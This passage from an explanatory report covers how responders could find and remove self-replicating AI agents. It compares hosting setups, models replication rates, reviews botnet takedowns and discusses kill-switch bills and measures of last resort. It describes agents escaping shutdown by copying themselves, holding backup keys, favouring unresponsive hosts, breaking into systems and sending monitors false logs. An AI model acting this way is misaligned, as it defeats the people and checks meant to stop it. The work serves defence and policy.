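The provider column below applies only to API-dependent agents.

| Where the agent runs | Can the host or operator stop it? | Can a model provider stop it? | Does cutting off money help? | What else can responders try? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary host | Yes | Yes | Yes, but slowly if it has credit | The host's network supplier |
| Server hidden by Tor | Yes, once someone finds the server | Yes, without finding the server | Yes, and payment records may reveal the host | A police search for the server |
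| Bulletproof host | It can, but it refuses | Yes | Partly, since many such hosts take cryptocurrency | Network suppliers, sanctions, seizure |
| Canister on the Internet Computer | One operator can't; a network vote can | Yes, if it calls one | Yes, once its prepaid credit runs out | A filter, which only keeps visitors away |
| Container on decentralised compute | Each operator can stop the copy on its own machine | Yes | Partly, depending on the currency | The operator's data centre or internet company |
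| Container inside a TEE | Yes, but the operator can't read its memory first | Yes | Partly, since nobody else holds the wallet's key | The developers' kill switch, if there is one |
| Ordinary server, with instructions or money on a blockchain | Yes, although the blockchain record remains | Yes | Only if an issuer can freeze the currency or an exchange refuses it | Watching the wallet for new addresses |

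## Removing every copy and checking that none is left

Even if every single takedown works, a population keeps growing if the agent makes new copies faster than responders remove old ones.

### How a few slow hosts can decide the outcome

The replication number, R, is the number of new copies a copy makes per day times its average lifetime in days. In an invented example, each copy makes a new one every 10 days, or 0.1 a day. Responsive hosts remove a copy after 5 days on average, so a copy there has an R of 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Unresponsive hosts take 50 days, which gives an R of 5.

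Most populations would have copies on both kinds of host. If a share p of new copies lands on unresponsive hosts, the overall figure is

R = 0.5 × (1 − p) + 5 × p = 0.5 + 4.5p.

R passes 1 when p is 0.5 ÷ 4.5, or about 11%.

| New copies that land on unresponsive hosts | R | What 100 copies become after five generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 3 |
| 5% | 0.73 | 20 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 77 |
| 20% | 1.4 | 538 |
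| 50% | 2.75 | about 15,700 |

In the 20% row, the population still grows even though hosts remove four out of five new copies within about a week.

The example also suggests that pressing one unresponsive host to act in weeks instead of months can help more than shaving days off the response of many good ones. In the 20% row, R is 1.4. If the responsive hosts halve their time to 2.5 days, R falls only to 1.2. If the unresponsive hosts halve theirs to 25 days, which is still very slow, R falls to 0.9 and the population starts to die out.

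The model does not account for chance, which matters when there are few copies. If copying and removal both happen at random times, a lone copy on a responsive host has a two-in-three chance of being removed before it copies itself, and one on an unresponsive host has a one-in-six chance. The model also omits limits on money and servers, such as the loss of income that shrank Spore.fun's population. It treats copies as if they had to be removed separately, although a model provider may be able to stop them all at once. It keeps p fixed, although p could rise if copies learn which hosts are unlikely to remove them.

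### Three copies and one API key

Suppose responders know of three copies. A and B run under one account at a hosting company, C runs at another company, and all three use the same API key.

| Step, taken on its own | Copies still working | How the population could recover |
|---|---|---|
| The first host shuts down A's server | B and C | B rents another server from the same account |
| The first host suspends the whole account | C | C sets up a copy at a third company |
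| The second host shuts down C's server | A and B | Either one sets up a copy elsewhere |
| The model provider revokes the key | None, but all three servers stay on | The copies have a second key in their settings, or somebody gives them a new one |

Revoking the key should come before the server shutdowns, because a copy that can't call a model can't react to them. If the shutdowns come first, and one host suspends its account on Monday but the other takes until Wednesday, C has a working key for two more days. At the copying rate in the example, there is an 18% chance that it makes a new copy in that time on a server nobody is watching.

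A few hours of preparation should come first. The provider can list every address that has used the key, which may turn up a fourth copy. The first host can save A's disk while the server is still running, and the settings on it will show whether the copies have a backup key. The provider or providers then revoke all the keys together, and both hosts cut the servers off from the network within the same hour. The hosts can then save the remaining disks and suspend the accounts, and responders can search the files for other copies, all without hurrying.

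If the three copies run their own models, there is no key to revoke, and the two hosts have to act at the same moment. If the second host refuses, removing A and B is still worthwhile because it cuts the rate of new copies by two-thirds. But C keeps running, and if the copies were in contact, C may notice that the other two have stopped answering.

In this example, it is worth spending a day looking for more copies before acting if the search has a fair chance of finding one. The three known copies together make only 0.3 new ones a day, whereas a missed copy on an unresponsive host would make five before its removal. Waiting a day would be hopeless if copies doubled every 53 minutes, as in Palisade's simulator. If C were emptying somebody's bank account, its host should cut it off immediately, and responders would have to accept that they may lose track of the others.

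### What came back after botnet takedowns

Police and security companies have tried many times to remove a whole population of malware at once, and some of these populations came back.

Emotet was a botnet that spread through spam email and whose operators sold access to the infected computers to other criminals. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took control of its infrastructure, according to Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). DW's *Investigators shut down 'world's most dangerous' malware* (2021) reports that the investigation leading up to this took two years. Police redirected the infected computers to their own servers, as The Record's *Global Operation Takes Down Part of Emotet, ‘World’s Most Dangerous Malware’* describes, and on 25 April they made the malware uninstall itself from all the infected computers.

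That takedown was about as thorough as one can be, but Emotet was back in November. Another botnet, TrickBot, had begun to install a new version of Emotet on computers it already controlled, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* (2021). TrickBot had itself survived a serious attempt to disrupt it in October 2020 (Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues, 2021). The researcher Vitali Kremez, quoted in HKCERT's *Emotet malware is back and rebuilding its botnet via TrickBot*, said that the takedown had not stopped Emotet's operators from obtaining the program that builds the malware or from setting up new control servers. According to Computer Weekly, Kimberly Goody of the security company Mandiant had warned at the time of the takedown that partners such as TrickBot could help rebuild Emotet.

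GameOver Zeus, which stole banking passwords, is in some ways a closer match to a population of agents, because its infected computers passed commands to one another instead of depending on a central control server. If one lost contact, it tried 1,000 new web addresses a week until it found its operators again. In June 2014, police in about a dozen countries and several security companies attacked both channels together. They gave the infected computers false lists of neighbours, which made them connect to the responders' machines, and a US court order blocked the backup addresses. A new version appeared about five weeks later, but it had to infect computers from scratch and stayed far smaller than the original.

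Responders gained control of Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers from November 2008, without removing the infections. Infected computers checked 250 web addresses a day for instructions, calculating the addresses from the date. A coalition of companies and researchers calculated the same addresses and registered them first. Conficker's developers then released a version that chose from 50,000 addresses a day, and the coalition persuaded registries in more than 100 countries to help block those too. The attackers eventually abandoned the worm, but many owners never cleaned their computers, and nearly a million were still infected six years later.

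The largest recent effort is Operation Endgame, in which police in Europe and North America act against several kinds of malware in the same week, then repeat the operation months later. Operation Endgame's *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks* lists rounds in May 2024, May 2025, November 2025 and June 2026. According to Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026), Eurojust, the EU agency that coordinates prosecutors, brought all the authorities together to plan the June round. They then took action against 326 servers and 142 web domains within a few days. Police also cleaned malware off 14,971 hacked websites, most of them owned by ordinary businesses such as restaurants and garages.

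Private researchers did much of the mapping. IBM's *StealC you later* (2026) describes how they collected as many samples as they could of StealC, a password-stealing program, and extracted each one's settings, including the addresses of its control servers. They also built a program that imitated an infected computer, to see what StealC's operators would send it. Responders could extract an agent's settings from a saved disk in the same way, and might run a decoy copy to see whether any other copy contacts it.

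StealC's operators rebuilt their infrastructure anyway. Presse Augsburg's *Operation Endgame* (2026) reports that much of it ran at Virtualine, a bulletproof host that police shut down in late October 2026. In November, police removed another 102 StealC servers. Help Net Security's *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider* (2026) reports that parts of Virtualine's network were still reachable after the October action.

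Other malware returned for similar reasons. Lumma, another password stealer, was close to its normal level two months after a takedown in May 2025. SC Media's *Lumma infostealer recovers from global clampdown* attributes this to the operation's failure to seize Lumma's central server. By February 2026, Lumma was again spreading on a large scale (Infobae's *LummaStealer resurge tras su desmantelamiento* (2026)). DanaBot, a target of the May 2025 Endgame round, came back after six months, according to Paganini (2025), in *New Danabot Windows version appears in the threat landscape after May disruption*. Its new control servers were hidden behind Tor (ThaiCERT's *DanaBot Resurfaces After Six-Month Hiatus Despite Major Takedown Operation* (2025)). Spamhaus' *Botnets disrupted worldwide...Operation Endgame is BACK!* (2025) warns that such operations rarely progress steadily, partly because police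 had to act against the malware Bumblebee in both 2024 and 2025.

These cases drew attention because the malware returned, so they don't show how often takedowns fail. German police say Endgame has disrupted 17 kinds of malware since 2024. Even a temporary takedown helps, since victims get months of relief and police get records. After the first round, for instance, investigators used a seized database to find one botnet's customers.

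### How a population of agents differs

Most botnets have a central point of control. In June 2026, Dutch police and the country's National Cyber Security Centre took action against 200 servers that controlled at least 17 million devices, an average of at least 85,000 per server (NCSC, 2026). Agents don't need control servers, because each copy chooses its own actions. For copies that reach their model through an API, the nearest equivalent is a shared API key or model provider. Copies that run their own models may have no central point of control, so responders would have to remove them one at a time.

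Leftover copies of an agent also matter more than leftover copies of a worm. The last million Conficker infections could still try to spread but did little else, because nobody was sending them orders. A leftover agent can rent a server or write to someone asking for money without being told to.

The people who rebuilt Emotet, StealC and Lumma had customers, savings and the original code, and the police had not caught them. An unsupervised agent has no gang to rebuild it, but a surviving copy could, and so could a person who kept the identity files. A different agent that had stored the files could also restart it, much as Emotet returned through TrickBot.

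### Removing copies through flaws in the framework

*Personality Self-Replicators* also suggests shutting down the copies by exploiting security flaws in the agent framework. People found many ways to hack OpenClaw in its first months. But Egg Syntax points out that framework developers fix flaws quickly and are getting more money to do it, and finds it hard to predict which side will gain.

Investigators have used this method against malware. The security company CyberArk found a flaw in the web page from which customers of the StealC malware ran their operations, and used it to watch one customer at work. Techzine's *Researchers hack malware gang via its own weak spot* reports that CyberArk kept some details secret so that StealC's developers couldn't fix the flaw. A flaw in the same page helped in the June 2026 takedown of StealC, according to Help Net Security's *Law enforcement hits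 StealC and Amadey malware networks* (2026).

Only criminals used StealC's control page, so breaking it hurt nobody else. But OpenClaw's users are mostly people like Alice, and a flaw that stops a stray copy of BobClaw would also stop the original on her desk. Keeping the flaw secret also leaves all those users open to thieves who may find it.

Responders could reduce this problem by telling the developers about the vulnerability first. The developers publish a fix, and attentive owners install it. The agents still vulnerable a month later are more likely to be ones nobody looks after. This is far from proof, because plenty of legitimate owners never update anything and a capable agent may update itself. Responders would still have to confirm what is on each machine before touching it.

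Once a responder has confirmed a copy on an ordinary hosting company's server, however, the company can cut it off. Exploiting flaws in the agent's framework is useful mainly when the company refuses to act or nobody knows where the server is, and then only if the responder can reach the agent. Many copies make outgoing calls but accept no incoming connections. Breaking into someone else's machine also requires legal authority, even to clean it.

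Nobody should automate the removal with a program that spreads by itself. In 2003, someone released Welchia, a worm that deleted another worm, Blaster, and installed Microsoft's fix for the flaw that both used. Its search for machines to clean generated so much traffic that it disrupted large networks, including some in the US government.

### Whether partial removal makes things worse

One reader of Egg Syntax's essay thought the worst response would be to remove some of the agents but not all of them. The survivors would be the ones hardest to kill, and they would then multiply, as bacteria can when a patient stops taking antibiotics too early. The reader concluded that responders shouldn't use a measure against a group of agents unless they are reasonably sure it will remove all of them.

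The worked example shows how this could happen. At first, the share of new copies landing on unresponsive hosts, p, is 10%, so R is 0.95 and the population is slowly dying out. Responders then remove every copy on the responsive hosts. If the survivors choose their next hosts at random, p stays at 10% and the decline continues. But if a copy writes in its memory file that its present host has left it alone, and its descendants inherit the note and use the same host, p climbs towards 100% and R towards 5.

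Malware has become harder to block before. Early versions of Zeus used central control servers, which defenders learned to block, and a version without them followed in 2011. Conficker and DanaBot also came back in forms that were harder to block. In all these cases, human developers studied what had gone wrong and redesigned the program. An agent might change its own files in a similar way, as the worm built by Guan and colleagues changed its code, but nobody has seen a population of agents adapt to takedowns.

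Egg Syntax agreed with the antibiotic comparison to the extent that evolution has begun, but was less worried when there are only a few agents and little mutation. Egg Syntax told another reader that an agent able to mutate and spread won't necessarily succeed, since "plenty of evolutionary lineages go extinct". Much would depend on how well agents can hide from model providers and on whether a typical mutation helps or harms a copy.

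The first reader also gave a reason to expect many copies. An agent with one unit of the cryptocurrency ether, enough for perhaps 500 million tokens of inference, could divide it among 100 copies. If a scammer emptied one copy's wallet, the other 99 would carry on. But each copy would have only enough for 5 million tokens, and the agent in the earlier cost example used 4.4 million a day. Most of the copies would have to start earning within about a day or stop. Agents have not been good at earning, so many of the copies would probably run out of money and stop.

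The reader's rule against partial removal seems too strict, because waiting gives the copies more time to evolve. Suppose that one new copy in 1,000 (another invented figure) has a change that makes it much harder to remove. The chance that at least one copy has such a change is about 1% if the population makes 10 more copies before responders act, and almost 100% if it makes 10,000. Acting early leaves fewer chances for such a change to appear, even if responders miss some copies.

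The antibiotic comparison is still useful for choosing between measures. A takedown campaign at cooperative hosts leaves the copies that are hardest to reach, while revoking a shared key affects those copies too. If responders have to start with the hosts, they should plan for the remaining copies and ask whether the R of those copies is below 1.

The same reader thought clumsy early replicators would do some good by using up the easiest money before more capable ones arrived and by giving responders practice. Egg Syntax accepted there might be a few such benefits, including an early warning, but thought the direct harm was clearer and expected there were less harmful ways to get the same benefits.

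### Estimating how many copies are missing

Two separate lists of copies can give a rough idea of how many are on neither. Suppose that a model provider's records point to 40 servers and payment records point to 30, and that 24 servers appear on both lists. The provider has found 24 of the 30 servers on the payment list, or 80%. If it has also found 80% of all copies, the total is

40 ÷ 0.8 = 50.

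The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different servers, so about four are probably missing.

Biologists count fish in a lake this way. A known weakness of the method is that it assumes a copy is equally likely to be on one list whether or not it is on the other. A copy that runs its own model on a hacked machine calls no model provider and pays no rent, so it would be missing from both lists and the estimate would be too low. Responders should treat the estimate as a minimum and try to add a different kind of list, such as complaints from victims.

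### How long to keep watching

After the takedown, each failed heartbeat call made with a revoked key shows the provider an address where a copy is still installed. Researchers similarly counted the remaining Conficker infections by tracking the infected computers that kept contacting domains the coalition had registered. The provider can pass its list of addresses to the hosts and track how many are still making calls. However, the calls from an address may also stop because the copy has found another key, so the host should confirm that each server is gone.

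Failed calls say nothing about copies that nobody knew of. For those, responders have to wait and see whether anything turns up, and malware has sometimes been quiet for a long time:

| Malware | What came before the quiet period | Time until it was active again |
|---|---|---|
| Lumma | Takedown in May 2025 | Weeks |
| GameOver Zeus | Takedown in June 2014 | About 5 weeks |
| StealC | Takedown in June 2026 | Less than 5 months |
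| Emotet | No takedown; it stopped by itself in February 2020 | More than 5 months |
| DanaBot | Takedown in May 2025 | 6 months |
| Emotet | Takedown in January 2021 | 10 months |

A period of inactivity may not mean that every copy is gone. The Emotet malware paused in 2020 for what Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls its longest absence up to then. Anyone who had tried a countermeasure that February could easily have believed that it had worked.

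A working agent should be harder to overlook than an idle botnet, because it keeps calling a model and using a server. Suppose that a surviving copy reveals its presence once every 30 days on average, perhaps because a victim complains or a provider recognises a passage from its identity files. If these signs appear at random, the chance of seeing none for t days is e^(−t/30), which is 37% after 30 days and 5% after 90. If responders initially thought there was a 20% chance they had missed a copy, that chance falls to about 8% after a month without signs and about 1% after three. The 30 days and the 20% are guesses, and responders with poor sources of information would need to wait much longer.

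The calculation doesn't work for a copy that is switched off. Its identity files may be in a backup that a hosting company made automatically, or on a server that the host suspended because of an unpaid bill, and may sit there for months until somebody restores the backup or pays the bill. The World Health Organization declares an Ebola outbreak over after 42 days without a new case, twice the longest time that the virus normally takes to cause symptoms. No similar waiting period works for a switched-off copy, because there is no limit on how long its text files can sit unused before they are used to restart it.

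Three months of active searching followed by at least a year of automatic checks would be a reasonable compromise. A year is longer than Emotet's ten-month absence and most prepaid hosting contracts. The automatic checks take little effort. Providers keep searching new traffic for distinctive passages from the identity files, and hosts keep the suspended accounts' payment details and login keys on a watch list. If another copy turns up, responders should find out how they missed it and start counting again from the day they remove it.

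## Who can order a shutdown, and the measures of last resort

Under their own terms of service, a host can suspend a customer and a model provider can revoke an API key. A government has to get involved when the company refuses, when the copy is on a private person's machine, or when no company is able to act. Politicians and researchers have also considered blunter measures, such as cutting off the electricity.

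### What needs a court

Police generally need a court's permission to seize a server against its owner's will. In the US, a judge can issue a search warrant if there is probable cause to believe the machine holds evidence of a crime. The police don't have to name a suspect, which helps when nobody controls the agent.

The police need a crime to investigate, though, so they can't act against a copy of BobClaw that does no harm. US computer-crime law mostly punishes people who break into machines knowingly or intentionally, and it is unclear how that applies to a break-in that no person intended. This may not matter much at the start of an investigation, when nobody can yet rule out a human attacker.

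Investigators have to enter a victim's computer to remotely remove an agent that has broken into it. Since December 2016, a US federal rule has let a single judge authorise remote searches of hijacked computers spread across five or more court districts. In April 2021, a court in Texas allowed the FBI to delete web shells, small programs that let hackers back into a machine, from hundreds of email servers across the country. The FBI tried to notify the owners, but it did not fix the flaw the hackers had used. An agent removed in this way could return through the same flaw unless the owner fixed it.

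### Servers in several countries

Palisade's test chain ran on servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. If the AI had really broken into those servers, an American warrant would not have authorised anyone to switch off the one in Finland.

The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities demand data from American companies wherever they store it. Investigators could use it to get a copy's identity files from an American host's data centre in Finland, but it doesn't give them the power to shut the server down.

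Formal requests from one government to another are slow. In 2013, a review group set up by President Obama found that the US took about ten months on average to answer foreign requests for electronic records. A population of agents that doubled every month would grow about a thousandfold in that time.

The Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty, has a faster procedure for saving evidence. Each member country keeps a contact point open around the clock, and one country can ask another to preserve data for at least 60 days while the requesting country prepares a formal request. Preserving the data doesn't stop the agent either. Canada, Finland and the US are members, but India had not joined as of 2025.

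The quickest step is to send each host a report, but responders should start the formal requests the same day in case a host refuses.

### The order that took two models offline

The US government has already used an export law to force a company to withdraw AI models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so the order in effect shut the models down worldwide, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), which summarises an article by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein. He argues that the government has enormous power over such models but no coherent rules for when to use it.

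Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) notes that the block was temporary. While it lasted, it would have stopped any agent that relied on API access to those two models and had no alternative, wherever its server was. It also cut off every legitimate user, including the Americans whom the order didn't cover. It worked only because one company controlled the models. A similar order to the developer of an open-weight model could stop new downloads from the developer's own site, but it couldn't stop people from using copies they already have.

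### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress proposed several new powers after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Three of the bills deal directly with stopping AI systems or agents:

| | AI Kill Switch Act | AI Emergency Button Act | Stop Rogue AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Ted Lieu, Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, Republican | John Kennedy, Republican | Josh Gottheimer, Democrat, and Mike Lawler, Republican |
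| What someone could switch off | A large provider's model, or one customer's access to it | An advanced model sold in the US | An agent's access to an organisation's own systems |
| Who decides | The Secretary of Homeland Security | The company that developed the model | The organisation |
| Would it stop an agent running an open-weight model on a rented server? | Almost certainly not | Probably not | Not directly |

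The *AI Kill Switch Act* (US Congress, 2026) is the most detailed proposal. Lieu and Moran introduced it in the House of Representatives on 23 July as H.R. 9917. It covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at cloud prices. It applies to companies that run such a system, offer it to others through an API or similar service, and earn at least $500 million a year from it.

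These companies would have to be able to stop inference, end users' access and shut the system down. They would also have to be able to suspend a particular account or "use pattern" that they or the Secretary of Homeland Security had identified as a risk. This last ability is the most useful against an API-dependent agent. If several providers could block a distinctive passage from the agent's identity files, it would be harder for the agent to switch between them.

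The Secretary could order a company to act after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. Unintended behaviour would count if it killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage. An AI system sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from a monitor would also count, as would a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

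A loss-of-control scenario doesn't require a minimum amount of harm. A copy of BobClaw that kept making copies nobody had asked for could qualify, even if all of them were writing product descriptions. But the order would have to be proportionate. In the earlier example, 100 copies shared 12 API keys, so a provider could stop them by suspending those keys and would have no reason to shut down the model for everyone else.

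The bill excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". This could cause a dispute about the case that prompted the bill, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company in OpenAI's position could claim that the exclusion applied.

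The company would carry out the order itself. Homeland Security would not get direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, but officials could inspect them afterwards. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, which could help responders trace copies. It would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and could also go to a federal appeals court. The request would not suspend the order, and the Secretary would have five days to answer it. Ignoring an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day. Over 25 days, that could reach $500 million, as much as the smallest covered company earns from its system in a year.

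The bill has very little effect on an agent that runs Qwen3.6-27B on a rented server. The model may well have cost less than $100 million to develop. Even if it cost more, the hosting company only rents out the machine and doesn't offer the model to anyone. Alibaba developed Qwen but can't stop inference on somebody else's server. The Secretary can update the definitions every year and has to consider how developers release their weights, but a wider definition still wouldn't give anyone a way to shut the agent down.

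Lieu seems to have had closed-weight models in mind instead. When he called for the bill to pass in 2026, he pointed to hacks by "advanced closed-weight models" (Ted Lieu's office, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Developers of closed-weight models keep the weights private, which is also why a shutdown order to the developer could work.

Kennedy's Senate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the US. The model's developer would decide when to use it, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). That would work for models the developer runs itself, but leading providers can already revoke access.

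A switch is much harder to build into an open-weight model. The switch would have to be in the software that runs the weights, and anyone who has the weights can use different software. A rule about sales also may not apply if the developer gives the model away.

The Stop Rogue AI Act is mainly about finding agents. It would direct the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to write standards for how organisations can list the agents on their systems, check who built and operates them, monitor them and revoke their access. Federal agencies and contractors would have to apply these safeguards when they buy and use agents. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the press release from Gottheimer's office, doesn't mention any government power to order a shutdown.

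These standards might help a company that finds BobClaw on its own network. They would help less with a server that BobClaw rented for itself, because no organisation keeps an inventory of what runs there. They could still help indirectly, by making identifiers common enough that a host could treat a missing one as a warning sign. GoDaddy, a large web hosting company, supports the bill, so at least one host is interested in such a system.

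None of the three bills had a clear path to becoming law that autumn. On 15 September, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators in both parties expected no movement on AI legislation. The next day Kennedy asked the Senate to advance his bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, and Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, cited sources who thought the only bill with a chance of passing before 2027 was a different one, which senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still writing.

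### Who should decide, and when

Kennedy argues that people must keep the ability to shut down an AI system that becomes uncontrollable. That alone doesn't explain why the law should require it when companies can already switch off their own models. A better reason is that a company may not want to switch off its model, because it loses money while the model is offline and may underestimate the danger. OpenAI, for instance, resumed its hacking tests only days before the attack on Hugging Face, despite the warnings it had received.

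A government can also misuse the power or use it by mistake. Stan (2026) writes in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* that the "catch" in the Kill Switch Act is that the Trump administration would decide when to order a shutdown. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but all three work for the same president. The courts provide an outside check, but only after the order has taken effect.

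Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, considers it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. The Kill Switch Act answers all three questions, but its answer to the third is very broad. Agents often do things that their operators didn't intend, such as deleting the wrong emails, and Congress presumably doesn't want an emergency order each time. The Act's loss-of-control trigger would be more useful if it required a minimum amount of harm or evidence that the agent was copying itself.

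Precision also matters because a shutdown can harm bystanders. Paul, asking which systems the law would cover, wanted to know whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses drug prescriptions. A hospital could also lose its software if a model it depends on went offline to stop somebody else's agent. To limit such harm, the Kill Switch Act directs the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether to require milder measures, such as slowing a model down or moving its users to an earlier version.

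A shutdown system can itself be attacked. An opinion piece in CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, argues that the Kill Switch Act would add new weaknesses to digital infrastructure. It compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip the US government promoted in the 1990s that would have let officials read private messages. The comparison is a little unfair, because the bill wouldn't give officials access to anyone's system. But someone who forged an order or broke into the shutdown system could take a widely used model offline. OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to an internal system twice in July, so a provider shouldn't assume that its shutdown controls are safe from its own agents.

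The piece favors mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability rules instead. These might prevent some agents from escaping, but they wouldn't help with a copy that is already running.

Software may also make the decision instead of people. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Software can react within seconds, which matters if copying takes less than an hour, but it will also stop some agents by mistake. As with hosts, a person should decide on anything permanent.

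### Cutting the power

Cutting off a data centre's electricity sounds like a sure way to stop an agent. The political scientist Jeff Colgan and his co-authors at Brown University and elsewhere looked into whether it would work. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the US could do it quickly within the law. They treat it as the last of six steps:

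| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor the AI system | Its developer, or the company using it | The system hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
| 2. Disconnect it voluntarily and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud company | It has credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines that the developer doesn't control |
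| 4. Shut down the data centre | The data centre's operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
| 5. Force others to cut its network connection | Network companies | Many companies have to act, and one missed connection is enough |
| 6. Cut the electricity | Power company, grid operator, government | The site has backup power, or the agent has computers abroad |

Officials would need the last step only if the earlier ones failed. Colgan and colleagues give four ways this could happen. The developer may be unwilling to act, or unable to. The AI system may have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against the developer. Or people may be unable to agree quickly enough that the system is out of control. A capable AI system could try to cause all four failures by deceiving or threatening the people in charge, so they aren't independent.

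The paper's example is a moderately dangerous agent on hardware that people can identify. A mid-sized company licenses a leading developer's private model, trains it further for hacking work and runs it in rented space at a data centre. The developer has no control over the modified model. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and power companies, and demands payments that it calls consulting fees. It also sends the company false logs, so the company's monitoring shows nothing unusual.

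The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not help here either. The mid-sized company is unlikely to earn $500 million a year from its system, so it wouldn't have to obey. The Secretary could send an order to the model's developer, but the developer can't reach the machines. This supports the paper's criticism that current proposals focus on who should decide and neglect how to carry out the decision.

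If the companies involved won't act, Colgan and colleagues see a court order as the realistic route and the power grid as "at best a weak backstop". They identify five ways a shutdown order could fail. One is that officials may not be able to find the machines. Running a model takes much less computing than training one, so many more sites could host the agent, and they are smaller and less visible than training sites. Another is that it isn't clear which laws and institutions would apply.

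A more basic problem is that operators design data centres to keep running on backup power when they lose their connection to the grid. The paper cites two recent events in which this happened. In one, in July 2024, about 60 data centres in Northern Virginia switched to their own backup power after a fault on a high-voltage line. Many sites store enough fuel for a day or two and can have more delivered. An order would therefore also have to cover the generators and batteries, and anyone who can get into the building to turn those off can probably unplug the right server instead.

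The paper excludes agents that can set themselves up elsewhere faster than people can find them and issue an order. These include most of the agents that worry Egg Syntax. A copy with 50 kilobytes of identity files could move to another host before a judge had read the application for a shutdown order.

Even if the copy stayed put, cutting the power would be wildly out of proportion. Suppose that a physical machine draws 500 watts and holds 50 small virtual servers, one of which belongs to BobClaw. BobClaw then accounts for 500 ÷ 50 = 10 watts. If the data centre draws 20 megawatts, cutting it off to stop BobClaw means switching off

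20,000,000 ÷ 10 = 2,000,000

times as much equipment as necessary, measured by its power use. The wattages are invented, but the conclusion would survive large changes to them.

### Counter-AI, internet shutdown and electromagnetic pulse

Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, considered what governments could do about a rogue AI that had spread around the world. His preliminary study covers three options: a specialised AI that fights the rogue one, a global shutdown of the internet, and an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion high above the Earth. All three would be hard to test in advance, and the last two would do enormous damage even if they worked.

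A counter-AI could do the least damage, because it might remove the rogue AI and leave everything else running. But it would have to break into machines whose owners won't cooperate, which is illegal in most countries without a court's permission. If it also spread by itself, it could cause the same kind of trouble as the Welchia worm, and responders would have two spreading programs to control. A more modest version is already realistic, since Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the attack on its systems.

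The internet can't be switched off from one place, because it consists of tens of thousands of separate networks. Each network announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach, and it disappears from the internet if it withdraws those announcements. In January 2011, the Egyptian government got the country's main internet companies to do this almost simultaneously, and most of Egypt was offline for five days, although one provider, Noor, stayed connected for several of them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, estimated the direct cost at $90 million or more. A worldwide shutdown would need the cooperation of governments that agree on very little, and it would disrupt hospitals, payments and food deliveries as well as the agents.

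It also might not remove any copies. An API-dependent agent would stop when it lost contact with its model provider, then resume soon after the connection returned. A weight-carrying agent could keep working on its own machine throughout. Meanwhile, responders couldn't email a host or look up an address. Cutting off one network for a few hours is more sensible, provided the network's operator uses the time to find and remove the copies.

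An electromagnetic pulse is a burst of energy that can damage electronics and power lines over a large area. When the US tested a nuclear weapon 400 kilometres above the Pacific in 1962, streetlights failed in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. An explosion at that height has a direct line of sight to roughly 3% of the Earth's surface, so covering the whole planet would take at least 34 explosions, even with no overlap. The pulse is weaker towards the edges of the area it covers, and it is hard to predict which machines would fail. Other countries might mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war. A copy of BobClaw's identity files could also survive on an unplugged memory stick.

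Governments might consider measures of last resort if the alternative were the end of civilisation. Egg Syntax compares the threat from small self-replicating agents to that of computer viruses, and nobody has proposed using nuclear weapons against those. A population of small agents could still become impossible to remove completely, even with extreme measures.

In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) separates catastrophes in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the second kind, he recommends investing immediately in resilience, so that an AI system has fewer weaknesses to attack. This advice suits small agents better than any of Vermeer's three options. If owners fix the flaws in their machines and hosts make it harder to open accounts automatically, each copy takes longer to find its next server. If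 that time doubles while the copies' average lifetime stays the same, R falls by half. A population with an R of 1.4 would drop to 0.7 and start to shrink, even if nobody finds the copies any faster.
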